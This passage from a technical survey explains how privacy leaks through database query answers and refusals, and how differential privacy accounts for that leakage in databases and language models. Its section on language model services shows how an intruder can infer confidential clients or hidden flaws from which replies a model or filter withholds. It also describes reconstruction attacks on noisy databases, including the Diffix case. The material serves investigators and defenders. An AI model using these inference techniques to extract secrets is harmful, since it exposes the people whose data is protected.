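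Collusion makes it hard to decide whose history to check. If the auditor checks each account separately, two accounts can each send one of the two queries that exposed Dodd's salary, and each history will look harmless. Pooling all the accounts' histories blocks this attack, but it lets one user use up the answers that the auditor can safely give to everyone.

Pooling also weakens the guarantee about refusals. A refusal still reveals nothing beyond what all the users' transcripts contain together, but a user who is refused because of somebody else's query may learn that another person has been asking about the same group.

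Deng (2010), in *Simulatable Auditing in Micro-Databases*, extended simulatable auditing to systems that release whole tables, with names removed and details such as age replaced by broader categories. Refusing to release a table can also reveal private information. For example, if a hospital refuses to release a table by age group and district, the user may infer that everyone in one age group in one district has the same illness. Deng proposed a strategy meant to prevent leaks from both released tables and refusals, while allowing more releases than the original simulatable approach.

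The defender can calculate what refusals reveal instead of making them uninformative. Lu, Vaidya and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*, work out everything that each refusal discloses and take it into account when judging later queries. Their method handles sums, maxima, minima and measures of spread, and treats the calculations as convex optimisation problems, which good general-purpose software can solve. Auditing must also be fast when users are waiting for an answer. For ranges of values, *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure* saves time by updating the limits from earlier queries instead of reanalysing the whole log.

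Investigators can use the same idea on a finished log. They start with all the databases that fit the answers. For each refusal, they discard every database for which the system would have answered the query. The remaining databases are the ones the intruder could not rule out.

An example that Shmatikov credits to Nissim shows how much a refusal can reveal. Suppose three values lie between 0 and 100, and the system refuses any query whose answer would narrow a value to a range one unit wide. It refuses $d_1+d_2$ and then reports that $d_2+d_3=50$. The answer alone leaves $d_2$ anywhere from 0 to 50. But the system would refuse the first query only if $d_1$ and $d_2$ were both between 0 and 1 or both between 99 and 100. The second answer rules out the higher range, so the attacker now knows all three values to within one unit, with $d_1$ and $d_2$ between 0 and 1 and $d_3$ between 49 and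 50.

To do this calculation, the investigator needs the exact refusal rule that was in force at the time. If the operator has since changed the rule, applying the new one to the old log may produce a wrong answer.

### When a language model service refuses

In a language model service, the model itself may decline a request, a filter may block the prompt before it reaches the model, or another filter may withhold the finished reply. Any of these decisions can leak a secret it depends on.

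Suppose a law firm's AI assistant has a filter that withholds any reply naming a confidential client. An intruder asks for a one-sentence description of each of 500 companies, and the assistant returns 488 descriptions and withholds 12. If the filter catches every reply that names a confidential client and withholds no others, the intruder now knows which 12 companies are confidential clients and that the other 488 are not.

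As with the door code, searching the delivered replies would find nothing, in this case because the filter removed every client's name. The correct reconstruction treats each withheld reply as a "yes" and each delivered reply as a "no", so the investigator needs a record of the withheld replies and what withheld them.

If a filter checks prompts instead of replies but compares each prompt with the client list, its decisions still leak the list in the same way. The filter can avoid this by blocking every question about whether a company is a client, without consulting the list. Its decisions would then be the same whatever the list contained, so its refusals would be simulatable with respect to the list, though they may still reveal something about the filter's own rules.

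Refusals by the model itself are harder to interpret. If a system prompt contains a secret and an instruction to protect it, the model processes the secret along with the question, and its decision to refuse can depend on both. But models also refuse for unrelated reasons, and because their output is sampled, they may refuse a question once and answer it the next time. A single refusal is therefore usually some evidence about the secret, but not proof.

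Suppose the law firm's assistant has no filter, and the model refuses to discuss a client 90% of the time and any other company 5% of the time. One refusal then multiplies the odds that a company is a client by 18. If the intruder initially put the probability at 1%, it rises to about 15%. A second refusal would raise it to about 77% if the two refusals were independent. They may well not be, since an alarming company name could trigger both, so the investigator should not simply multiply the odds for every repeated question.

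The same problem arises with dangerous know-how, where nobody has a list of secrets in advance. Suppose an operator has told a model not to describe exploitable software flaws, and an intruder asks it to review ten files. If the model reviews nine normally and declines to comment on the tenth, the intruder can infer that the tenth probably contains an exploitable flaw. That is much less than a working exploit, but an investigator who counted the refusal as a successful defence would miss the leak.

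Replies that stop partway can reveal more than a yes or no. If a filter cuts off a list of companies as soon as the model names a client, the stopping point may show which name triggered it. Twenty simple decisions to answer or refuse could also reveal the six-digit door code, just as twenty yes-or-no answers did, if each decision depends on the code in a suitable way. An upper bound based on counting possible replies must therefore count refusals and interruptions as replies.

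Operators can avoid much of this leakage by checking a user's access rights before the service retrieves any protected material. If a user has no right to see personnel files, the assistant can give the same refusal whether or not the requested file exists. As with databases, the service will also refuse some questions whose answers would have been harmless. This check does not make the answers given to authorized users safe.

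If the secret has already reached the model, an investigator can test whether it influenced the refusals. The investigator reruns the intruder's prompts on the same version of the system, first with the real secret and then with plausible substitutes, repeating each run enough times to estimate how often the system refuses. If the rate changes with the secret, the refusals carried information about it, and the investigator can use the estimated rates to calculate how far each refusal could have shifted the odds between candidate secrets. If the rates look the same, that is useful evidence, but not proof, that the refusals carried little information about the secret. A small difference may need thousands of runs to detect, and the investigator may not have tried the substitute that would have changed the result.

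## Privacy accounting over many queries

A database operator can answer every question but add random noise to each total, instead of refusing some questions. A true count of 40 might then come out as 43. An investigator has to work out how much the intruder could have learned from many such answers together.

### Rebuilding a database from noisy answers

In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that a little noise gives almost no protection against someone who can ask enough questions. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) describes two versions of the attack. In both, each of $n$ people has a secret value of 0 or 1, such as whether they have a disease. The intruder knows who is in the database and asks how many people in a chosen group have a 1. Every answer is wrong by at most $E$.

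In the first version, the intruder asks about every possible group and then picks any list of 0s and 1s that fits all the answers to within $E$. That list can be wrong about at most $4E$ people. If it were wrong about more, it would have either more than $2E$ false 0s or more than $2E$ false 1s. The intruder asked about exactly that group, and the list's count for it would differ from the true count by more than $2E$. But both counts are within $E$ of the answer, so they can differ by at most $2E$. In a database of 1,000 people with errors of up to 50, the intruder therefore gets at least 800 people right.

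Asking about every possible group of people is impractical, because even 1,000 people form more groups than anyone could ask about. A second version of the attack uses random groups, and the number it needs is proportional to $n$, the number of people. A linear program finds a value between 0 and 1 for each person that fits the answers, and the intruder rounds each value to 0 or 1. The number of wrong values grows with $E^2$, where $E$ is the largest error in any answer, so the attack works when $E$ is well below $\sqrt n$. For 10,000 people, $\sqrt n$ is 100, so with errors of up to about ten the intruder would probably still recover most people's values.

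Errors larger than $\sqrt n$ stop the second attack, but Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues warn that a system can prevent reconstruction without preserving privacy. For example, it could answer every question from a random half of the records and scale up the result. Nobody could reconstruct the unused half, but the system might reveal everything about the half it used.

The second approach has worked on a real product. Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, attacked Diffix, a commercial system that adds noise to database counts, during a bounty programme run by its maker, Aircloak. They tried to find out which loans in a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank had a particular status. Diffix adds more noise to longer queries, so they used short arithmetic formulas on the client numbers to select nearly random groups. With 3,500 queries and noise with a standard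 deviation of 4, they recovered every status in a range containing 73 loans, and then in ranges containing 110, 130 and 142. Aircloak later said it had fixed the weakness.

An investigator can run the same linear program on an intruder's log and compare the result with the real database. The number of correct entries gives a lower bound on disclosure, since the intruder could have done the same calculation. But the intruder may not have known how accurate the result was, since many different databases can fit the same answers, as *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out. A failure of the linear program gives no upper bound, because another method might succeed.

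### What epsilon means for an intruder's odds

Differential privacy can supply an upper bound. Let $M$ be the procedure that produces the noisy answers, and let $D$ and $D'$ be any two databases that differ in one person's record. $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$P[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

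If $\delta=0$, no output is more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely under one database as under the other. By Bayes' rule, seeing the output can change the intruder's odds between the two databases by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, that factor is about 1.1, so an intruder who thought the two equally likely can become at most 52.5% sure of either. With $\varepsilon=1$, the limit is 73%. With $\varepsilon=10$, the factor is about 22,000, which could raise the intruder's confidence from 1% to more than 99%.

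The same limit applies to *membership tests*, which check whether a person's record is in the data. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, a test that wrongly flags 5% of absent people can correctly flag at most about 5.5% of those present. *A statistical framework for differential privacy* (2008) concludes that such tests are virtually useless when $\varepsilon$ is small.

The guarantee holds whatever the intruder already knew, even every other record in the database. This removes much of the prior-knowledge problem that query auditing had. But $\varepsilon$ covers only one record, so if a hospital stores each visit as a separate record and a patient has made 20 visits, the limit for that patient is $20\varepsilon$.

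For a count, the usual method is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. One person changes a count by at most 1, so noise with a scale of $1/\varepsilon$ is enough for $\varepsilon$-differential privacy. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the noisy count is off by 10 on average.

### Adding up the loss

The *privacy loss* of an answer $a$ is the logarithm of the factor by which it shifts the odds:

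$$L(a)=\ln\frac{P[M(D)=a]}{P[M(D')=a]}.$$

The probability of a whole series of answers is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the total loss is

$$L(a_1,\dots,a_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{P[a_i\mid a_1,\dots,a_{i-1},D]}{P[a_i\mid a_1,\dots,a_{i-1},D']}\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}\varepsilon_i.$$

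Under *basic composition*, the epsilons of the answers add up, even if the adversary chooses each query based on earlier answers. A hundred answers at $\varepsilon=0.1$ each give a total of $\varepsilon=10$.

That total allows for every answer pointing the same way. In practice some answers make a person's presence look more likely and others make it look less likely, so much of the loss cancels out. *Advanced composition* takes advantage of this by accepting a small probability $\delta$ that the loss exceeds the stated total:

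$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}}=\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)}+k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1).$$

For the same 100 answers and $\delta=10^{-6}$, the first term is 5.26 and the second is 1.05, for a total of about 6.3. The maximum shift in the odds falls from a factor of about 22,000 to about 550. With fewer than 35 answers at these settings, basic composition gives the smaller total, so an investigator should calculate both.

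Advanced composition still uses only the largest possible loss for each answer. Newer methods keep more information about how likely each size of loss is. A *Rényi accountant* records an average of the loss that gives extra weight to large values, with a number $\alpha$ setting how much extra. These averages add up from one answer to the next. At the end, the accountant converts the total $\rho$ into an ordinary epsilon, using a formula given by Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*:

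$$\varepsilon=\rho+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha-1}.$$

A *numerical accountant* keeps the whole probability distribution of each query's privacy loss. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it can combine these distributions efficiently with the fast Fourier transform.

Suppose a database answers 100 counts and adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each. Each count contributes $\alpha/(2\times10^2)$ to the Rényi total, so 100 contribute $\alpha/2$. With $\delta=10^{-6}$, epsilon is smallest, at about 5.8, when $\alpha$ is about 6.3. An exact calculation for the same noise gives about 4.9, because it avoids the information lost in converting the Rényi total to epsilon.

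A hundred counts with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 10 reveal as much about one person as a single count with noise of standard deviation $10/\sqrt{100}=1$. By the same rule, if Diffix's noise was independent from query to query, a loan that matched a third of the 3,500 queries had about as much protection as a single count with noise of standard deviation 0.12. Rounding such a count to the nearest whole number would almost always give the true answer.

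### When the intruder decides when to stop

These composition rules assume that the number of answers and the epsilon of each are fixed before the first query. An intruder commits to neither and may stop as soon as the answers become revealing.

Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, found that adding up the epsilons afterwards still gives a valid result with basic composition, but may not with advanced composition. Heads is unlikely to be 20 ahead after 100 tosses of a fair coin, but it is more likely to be 20 ahead at some point along the way, and someone who can stop at any time can stop then. Similarly, an intruder who watches the answers can stop when the privacy loss is high.

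Rogers and colleagues proposed two tools. A *privacy filter* cuts off access before the privacy loss exceeds a preset budget. A *privacy odometer* has no budget, but gives a running upper bound on the loss that, with high probability, is correct at every point in the sequence of queries. If a filter was running during the intrusion, the investigator already has an upper bound; otherwise, they need an odometer. Rogers and colleagues proved that in some cases an odometer's bound must be slightly weaker than a filter's, because it has to be correct at every possible stopping point.

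Their original versions were too loose for practical use. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, removed most of the penalty. When $\delta$ covers only the chance of an unusually large total, their filter allows queries to continue as long as

$$\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)\sum_i\varepsilon_i^2}+\tfrac12\sum_i\varepsilon_i^2\;\le\;\varepsilon_{\text{budget}}.$$

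A hundred answers, each with an epsilon of 0.1, use about 5.8 of the budget. This is less than the 6.3 from advanced composition because the second term is smaller, even though the user can now choose each epsilon along the way. One of their odometers gives about 6.2 for the same answers if it was tuned in advance for a total of roughly that size. An investigator should fix that setting before looking at the log, because choosing it afterwards to get the lowest figure would invalidate the limit.

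Regehr and colleagues proved that running the finished log through a numerical accountant can understate the privacy loss when the user chose the queries adaptively. This can happen because queries may be revealing in different ways. One might leak a little every time, while another usually leaks nothing but occasionally leaks a lot, and an intruder can switch between them based on the results so far. Exact accounting is safe for every possible budget only if the allowed queries, and all combinations of them, can be ranked from least to most revealing, which rules out nearly all realistic sets of queries. They also proved that the true epsilon and delta exceed the intended ones by at most a factor that grows slowly with the number of queries. The odometer is the safer choice for a figure that has to withstand challenge.

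### Different people lose different amounts

A standard privacy accountant calculates the privacy loss for the worst-affected person. Most people's loss is smaller, because many queries don't concern them. If a hospital counts its patients with diabetes, removing the record of a patient without diabetes would not change the count, so the query adds nothing to that patient's privacy loss.

Feldman and Zrnic showed how to track privacy loss separately for each person. Suppose a patient matches only four of the 100 counts released with Gaussian noise. The Rényi calculation for that patient gives an epsilon of about 1.1, compared with 5.8 for someone who matches all of them. To make this a formal guarantee, their system excludes a person's data from later answers once that person's privacy budget runs out.

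If no such system was running, an investigator can still use the individual figures to see which patients were most exposed. The figures are not guarantees, because the intruder may have chosen queries based on earlier answers. They are also sensitive, because each patient's figure depends on which queries the patient matched. A list of the most exposed patients could therefore reveal who has the disease the intruder was asking about.

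### The loss from the answers actually given

The totals so far describe what the answers could have revealed in a bad case. An investigator has the actual answers and can calculate how far they shifted the odds. *Accuracy First* (2017) calls this the *ex-post privacy loss*, which is the largest value of $L(a)$ for the output $a$ that the system released, over all pairs of databases that differ in one record.

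*Actual Knowledge Gain as Privacy Loss in Local Privacy Accounting* (2023) gives an example with three noisy yes-or-no answers, each of which can shift the odds by a factor of 1.5. In the worst case, all three point the same way and the odds change by a factor of $1.5^3=3.375$. If the answers are yes, no and yes, the second cancels the first, and the odds change by a factor of only 1.5.

The difference can be much larger over a long log. Suppose each of 100 answers shifts the odds on one patient's diagnosis up or down by a factor of $e^{0.1}$. If 55 answers point towards the diagnosis and 45 point away from it, the net loss is $10\times0.1=1$. The intruder's odds on that diagnosis have risen by a factor of about 2.7, although advanced composition allows for a factor of 550. As Whitehouse and colleagues note, the losses add up in this way no matter when the intruder stopped, provided the decision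 to stop depended only on the answers.

The privacy loss calculated for one patient from a finished query log is probably the most useful measure of how much those queries exposed that patient, but it is easy to misuse. The investigator needs the exact noise distribution behind every answer, and the result doesn't apply to other patients. If the intruder still has access, the investigator must also add the worst-case loss for every further query the intruder could make.

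The calculation must also use exactly what the intruder saw. Suppose the system rounded each noisy count before displaying it. The unrounded figure might reveal almost nothing about a patient, while other figures that round to the same number reveal much more. The loss from the rounded number is then higher than that from the unrounded figure in the system's records. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) shows that the probability of a loss above a given size can also rise when software merely reprocesses an output. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) compares several formal definitions of ex-post loss and finds that only some still hold after this kind of processing.

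Publishing the calculated privacy losses can itself disclose private information. *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy* (2021) gives a case in which the exact loss for one person reveals the answer that the noise was added to hide. An investigator who tells each patient their exact loss may therefore undo some of the noise's protection.

### From epsilon to the chance of reconstruction

An epsilon of 10 sounds alarming, but its effect depends on what the intruder is trying to learn. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, turned epsilon into a limit on the chance of reconstructing a record. Let $\kappa$ be the chance that the intruder's best guess would have succeeded without any answers. With $\delta=0$, the chance afterwards is at most

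$$\kappa\,e^{\varepsilon}.$$

If a record has a million equally likely values, $\kappa$ is one in a million, and an epsilon of 10 limits the chance of success to about 2.2%. If the secret is a yes-or-no diagnosis and the intruder starts with an even chance of guessing it, the formula gives a value far above 100%, so it doesn't limit the intruder's success. This is why *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) cautions that a reconstruction rate may not be informative without the baseline.

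Balle and colleagues assume an intruder who knows every record except one. In their experiments with image classifiers, training with quite large values of epsilon was enough to stop their best attacks. According to their theory, this is because a target with many independent details, such as an image, is so hard to guess at the start that even a large improvement in the odds leaves success very unlikely. But an intruder who already has most of the record starts with a much higher chance of guessing the rest, $\kappa$, which the investigator has to estimate.

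Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, obtained tighter limits on the intruder's success by using the full trade-off between false alarms and missed detections. The limit is the share of present records that the best possible membership test detects when its false-alarm rate is set to $\kappa$.

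For the 100 counts with Gaussian noise and a record with a million possible values, a version of Balle and colleagues' formula suited to that noise limits the adversary's chance of guessing the record to about 116 in a million. The newer rule lowers that limit to about 87 in a million. For a yes-or-no secret that the adversary starts with a 50% chance of guessing, the newer rule's limit is 84%. The same log could therefore badly expose a diagnosis while leaving a detailed record almost completely safe.

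The choice of method matters even more for the 2020 US Census. Kulynych and colleagues consider its state-level data, released with $\varepsilon=10.6$ and $\delta=10^{-10}$. Under a standard calculation, the data could raise the success rate of guessing someone's attribute by more than 99 percentage points. A Rényi calculation lowers that bound to 73 points, and their own method lowers it to 52.

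For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the limit on how much an intruder's accuracy can improve is far below one percentage point. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because someone who always guesses "no disease" is already right 99.99% of the time and has almost no room to improve. An investigator who cares about the few people with the disease should instead ask how likely the intruder was to identify one of them.

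### Noise has to come before the intrusion

All these limits depend on randomness already in the system when the intruder asked the questions. Suppose a database returns an exact count of 40, which would have been 39 without one patient. The probability of seeing 40 is 1 with that patient and 0 without, so the ratio is infinite and the privacy loss is unbounded. Adding noise to the stored answers afterwards doesn't help, because the intruder already has the originals.

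Even when the loss is infinite, an intruder who doesn't know the other 39 patients may learn very little from the exact count. Differential privacy allows for an intruder who does know them, and the exact count tells that intruder whether the remaining patient is included. For exact answers, the investigator has to return to the auditing methods that find which databases still fit the log.

Some noise gives no finite bound. Suppose the system adds a random whole number between −5 and 5. If the true count is 40 with the patient included, the system may return 45. Without the patient, the highest possible answer would be 44, so an answer of 45 proves that the patient is in the data. The system must calibrate its noise so that such a revealing answer is impossible or extremely unlikely.

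If the system used calibrated noise, collusion is much easier to handle than in query auditing. The investigator can add up the privacy losses across all accounts, and the total limits what any group of account holders could have learned together. If a filter capped that total, the cap gives an upper bound even if the log is lost, provided the investigator can show that the filter and the noise worked correctly throughout.

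## Privacy accounting for language models

A developer can add calibrated noise while training a language model, or an operator can add it to each answer the model gives. Noise added during training limits what an intruder can learn about the training data, and that limit stays the same however many questions the intruder asks. If the noise is added to the answers instead, each answer uses up part of a privacy budget, so the investigator needs to know how many answers the model gave.

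### Noise during training

For each text sequence in a batch, ordinary training computes a *gradient*, the small change to the parameters that would make the model predict that sequence better. It then applies the average of these gradients. The usual private method, DP-SGD, first shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit, so that no single sequence can move the parameters far. It then adds Gaussian noise to the total. A privacy accountant adds up the privacy loss over all the training steps.

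The finished parameters are now a noisy output, like the noisy counts in the previous section. Whatever the service later computes from them is *post-processing*, which cannot weaken the guarantee. Let $\theta$ be the parameters and $T$ the whole transcript. Once $\theta$ is fixed, the training data has no further effect on the answers, so with $\delta=0$,

$$P(T\mid D)=\sum_\theta P(T\mid\theta)\,P(\theta\mid D)\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\sum_\theta P(T\mid\theta)\,P(\theta\mid D')=e^{\varepsilon}P(T\mid D').$$

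The privacy guarantee from training holds for any number of queries, and even if an intruder steals the parameters, so the defender does not need a query log. It no longer holds if the service goes back to the original data, for example by retrieving documents that were also in the training set. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) points out that a computation that reads the raw data again is not post-processing.

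Google has trained a one-billion-parameter model with differential privacy from scratch. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee of $\varepsilon\le2.0$ and $\delta\le1.1\times10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. An adversary who starts out 50% sure that a given sequence was in the training data can therefore become at most about 88% sure. The developers also gave the model the first 50 tokens of roughly a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorised text, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without this protection had memorised some.

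The loss of quality is large. VaultGemma correctly answers 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, an unprotected model of similar size. Its developers compare it to unprotected models from about five years earlier. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, it scores 39%, while GPT-2, from 2019, scores 48%. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measures factual accuracy in longer answers. VaultGemma averages 43% on AI topics, compared with 52% for Gemma 3 1B and 28% for GPT-2. On science topics, VaultGemma and GPT-2 both average about 39%.

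Google does not seem to have released a successor. Judging by their titles, none of the posts from December 2025 to 2 October 2026 in Google Research's *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention* list announces one.

Many developers apply DP-SGD only when they fine-tune an existing model on private data. The privacy guarantee then covers the fine-tuning data but not the much larger pretraining dataset, so an investigator should check which stages of training used DP-SGD.

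### Votes with noise: PATE

A method called PATE leaves training alone and protects each answer. Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Private Prediction*, describe how it works for classification, where each answer is one label from a short list:

1. The operator splits the training records into separate parts, say 250, and trains a model, called a teacher, on each.
2. For each query, every teacher votes for a label.
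3. The operator adds Gaussian noise to the vote counts and returns only the label with the highest noisy count.

Each record is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. With a noise standard deviation of 40, one of Chadha and colleagues' settings, each label adds $\alpha/1600$ to the Rényi total. With $\delta=10^{-6}$, the conversion from the previous section allows 27 labels within $\varepsilon=1$ and gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 6.5 for 1,000 labels.

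This calculation assumes the worst case for every query. If 245 of the 250 teachers agree, noise of this size almost never changes the winner, whichever way one teacher votes, so the true loss is much smaller. A *data-dependent* analysis takes advantage of this. But its epsilon depends on how the teachers voted, so it is not safe to publish without added noise, like the exact losses in the previous section.

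The operator can also use the noisy labels to train a new model, called a student, and give users access only to the student. The student can answer any number of questions with no further privacy loss, again because of post-processing.

### Why ordinary sampling is not enough

Language models pick their tokens at random, but ordinary sampling alone does not make their answers private, because it does not limit how much one record can change the token probabilities.

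Suppose a model has memorised a ten-digit phone number and gives each correct digit a probability of 0.999. If the record had not been in the training data, each digit would have had a probability of about 0.1. Seeing the whole number multiplies the odds that the record was in the data by nearly ten billion. For another record, the odds might change by almost nothing. The operator cannot tell in advance how much each record will change the odds, so there is no useful epsilon to state. Many services also sample only from the few most likely tokens, and seeing a token that the model could never have picked without the record makes the odds infinite.

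*Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that writes synthetic text resembling a private collection. It makes sampling private by limiting how much each private text can affect the choice of token. The system puts each private text into a separate prompt and runs the model on a batch of about 250 prompts. For every prompt, the model computes *logits*, the scores that it turns into token probabilities. The system forces the logits into a fixed range, such as −10 to 10, averages them across the batch, divides by a temperature of 2, and samples one token from the resulting probabilities. It appends that token to every prompt and repeats.

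One prompt can now change the probability of any token by a factor of at most $e^{0.04}$, a change of about 4%. If the batch contained only one prompt, the same range would allow a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so most of the protection comes from averaging.

Each token adds $\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{10}{250\times2}\right)^2=0.0002$ to a running total $\rho$, which converts to $\varepsilon=\rho+\sqrt{4\rho\ln(1/\delta)}$. With $\delta=10^{-6}$, a batch can produce 87 tokens (about a paragraph) at $\varepsilon=1$, or about 6,800 at $\varepsilon=10$. The batches share no texts, so this limit applies to each batch separately. This let Amin and colleagues generate between 2,500 and 200,000 examples per dataset, with $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 10.

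Their system saves more of the privacy budget by also running the model on a public prompt. If the public and private predictions are similar, according to a noisy test, it samples the token from the public prediction, which uses none of the budget. For movie records with a fixed layout, where punctuation and field names are easy to predict, this raised the output at $\varepsilon=1$ from about 94 records to 893.

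The method suits synthetic data better than a question-answering service because it relies on each text having little influence on the output. A useful answer to a question about one customer's loan must depend heavily on that customer's file.

### Private next-token prediction

PMixED, which Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024), in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, introduced, combines PATE's separate models with ordinary sampling. They divided a dataset into 80 parts and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on each. To produce a token, PMixED does the following:

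1. It picks each of the 80 models with a probability of 3%, so it usually uses two or three. If it picks none, it uses the original public GPT-2.
2. It mixes each chosen model's token probabilities with those of the public model, giving the private model as much weight as it can without letting the mixture move more than a set distance from the public probabilities.
3. It averages the mixtures and samples the token.

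Because every mixture stays close to the same public prediction, removing one private model changes the average only slightly. The proof requires sampling each token from the full probability distribution. Flemings and colleagues warn that always taking the most likely token, or choosing only among the top few, could leak more.

PMixED produced 1,024 tokens with $\varepsilon=8$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$. The measure of quality was *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On a set of Wikipedia articles, the public model scored 38.6, PMixED 32.0 and a model fine-tuned without privacy protection 25.1. PMixED could produce 8,192 tokens at the same $\varepsilon$ by relying more on the public model, which raised its perplexity by 1.6.

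In this research, a "query" is one token, so 1,024 queries amount to two or three pages of text. An intruder could use up that allowance in one conversation.

*Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024) describes an adaptive version that performs much better. It calculates the privacy loss for each token from the actual predictions instead of assuming the worst case. The system removes each private model in turn, recomputes the average, and bases the loss on the largest change. If a noisy test finds that the private and public predictions differ too much, the system sends the query to the public model. On the Wikipedia articles, it produced 99,840 tokens at $\varepsilon=5.248$.

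Publishing this epsilon leaks information, as with PATE's data-dependent analysis, and so does cutting a user off when the epsilon reaches a limit. The epsilon is therefore better suited to a confidential investigation than to a public privacy guarantee.

### Documents that the service retrieves

None of this protects documents that a service retrieves and puts in the model's context. Private retrieval systems have to limit how much each document can affect the answers. Zhang divides these systems into three groups by when they spend their privacy budget.

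Some systems add noise to every answer. A typical one splits the retrieved documents into groups, runs the model once on each, and takes a noisy vote on the next token. Tang (2026), in *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, instead protects a few keywords and has the model write the answer from them, which uses no more of the privacy budget. These systems often report an epsilon of about 10, but that covers only one answer, so the total after 100 answers is 1,000. Advanced composition does not help when each answer has such a large epsilon, and Zhang calculates that even the best possible general composition rule lowers the total by less than 0.001.

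Other systems use Feldman and Zrnic's method to give each document its own privacy budget and drop the document when its budget runs out. *Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer against a document's budget only if the document's relevance to the question exceeds a threshold. In the main experiments, each document could contribute to only one answer. The system answered 100 questions at a total epsilon of 10 and in most cases did better than the same model without retrieval. Counting every answer separately required an epsilon above 1,000 for similar quality.

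This works well if the questions concern different documents. If a quarter of all questions need the same document, Zhang calculates an even chance that the document will be used up in fewer than three questions. This protects well against an intruder who keeps asking about one patient, but it also lets the intruder use up documents that other people need.

The third approach generates a private synthetic version of the whole collection and retrieves only from that. One such system has an epsilon of 10 however many questions it answers, because retrieving from the synthetic version is post-processing, but it cannot retrieve details that the synthetic version left out.

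| Method | Output | Total ε | Output per unit of ε | What ε covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in training (VaultGemma) | Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | One 1,024-token sequence |
| PATE, noise of 40 | 1,000 labels | 6.5 | 154 labels | One training record |
| PMixED | 1,024 tokens | 8 | 128 tokens | One of 80 parts of the data |
| Adaptive PMixED | 99,840 tokens | 5.2, data-dependent | 19,000 tokens | One part of the data |
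| Synthetic text, Amin and colleagues | 87 tokens per batch | 1 | 87 tokens | One private prompt |
| Retrieval, noise in each answer | 100 answers | 1,000 | 0.1 answers | One document |
| Retrieval, budget per document | 100 answers | 10 | 10 answers | One document |
| Retrieval from a synthetic collection | Unlimited | 10 | Unlimited | One document |

The per-unit figures are only a rough guide, because privacy loss often does not grow in proportion to the amount of output and the methods use different values of $\delta$.

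Private retrieval works poorly when only one document holds the answer. Grislain (2024), in *RAG with Differential Privacy*, found that it works best when enough documents contain parts of the answer, as expected of a method that hides each document's influence. The loss of accuracy can also cancel out the benefit of retrieval. *ScoreShield* (2026) adds noise to the scores that rank documents. In one test with Gemma 3 12B, accuracy was 46% without retrieval and 55% with ordinary retrieval, but only 40% with private scores at $\varepsilon=10$. It rose to 52–55% at $\varepsilon=100$, but that privacy guarantee is too weak to limit much of what an adversary can learn.

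An operator can also undo the protection by showing users the source documents beside the service's answer, because an intruder who sees a document knows for certain that it is in the collection. Zhang shows that this forces $\delta$ to 1, where the guarantee provides no protection whatever the value of $\epsilon$.

### Measured leakage and the proved bound

Chadha and colleagues attacked PATE and three related systems to measure how much they actually leaked.

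The audit compared systems built on two datasets that differed in one record, querying each system repeatedly and recording how often each answer came up. If the frequencies differ by more than chance allows, the difference gives a lower bound on how much the system leaks. One teacher's vote among 250 has so small an effect once noise is added that the audit needed about 100 million trials per query. Retraining PATE's teachers that often was not feasible, so the audit used a smaller number of training runs to estimate how they vote and simulated the rest.

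The attacker's powers varied in two ways. The extra record could be ordinary or deliberately mislabelled, and the attacker was either allowed to repeat the most revealing query or limited to ordinary queries.

For PATE and its two closest relatives, the exact loss calculated for a given set of votes was below the proved data-dependent bound, so the existing proofs overstate the leakage. Real attacks came closer to the exact figure when one record could more easily change a teacher's vote. PromptPATE, whose teachers are language model prompts that each contain a single private example, leaked nearly the maximum under repeated queries. PATE leaked less because it randomly shuffles records between teachers. When attackers had to use ordinary queries, leakage fell sharply for every method and was negligible for PATE.

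An investigator can tell from the log how the attacker queried the model. If the attacker repeated one query hundreds of times, the full privacy bound is the appropriate estimate of what was disclosed, but varied, ordinary questions probably disclosed much less. The operator can remove most of the advantage of repeating a query by storing the first answer and returning it each time.

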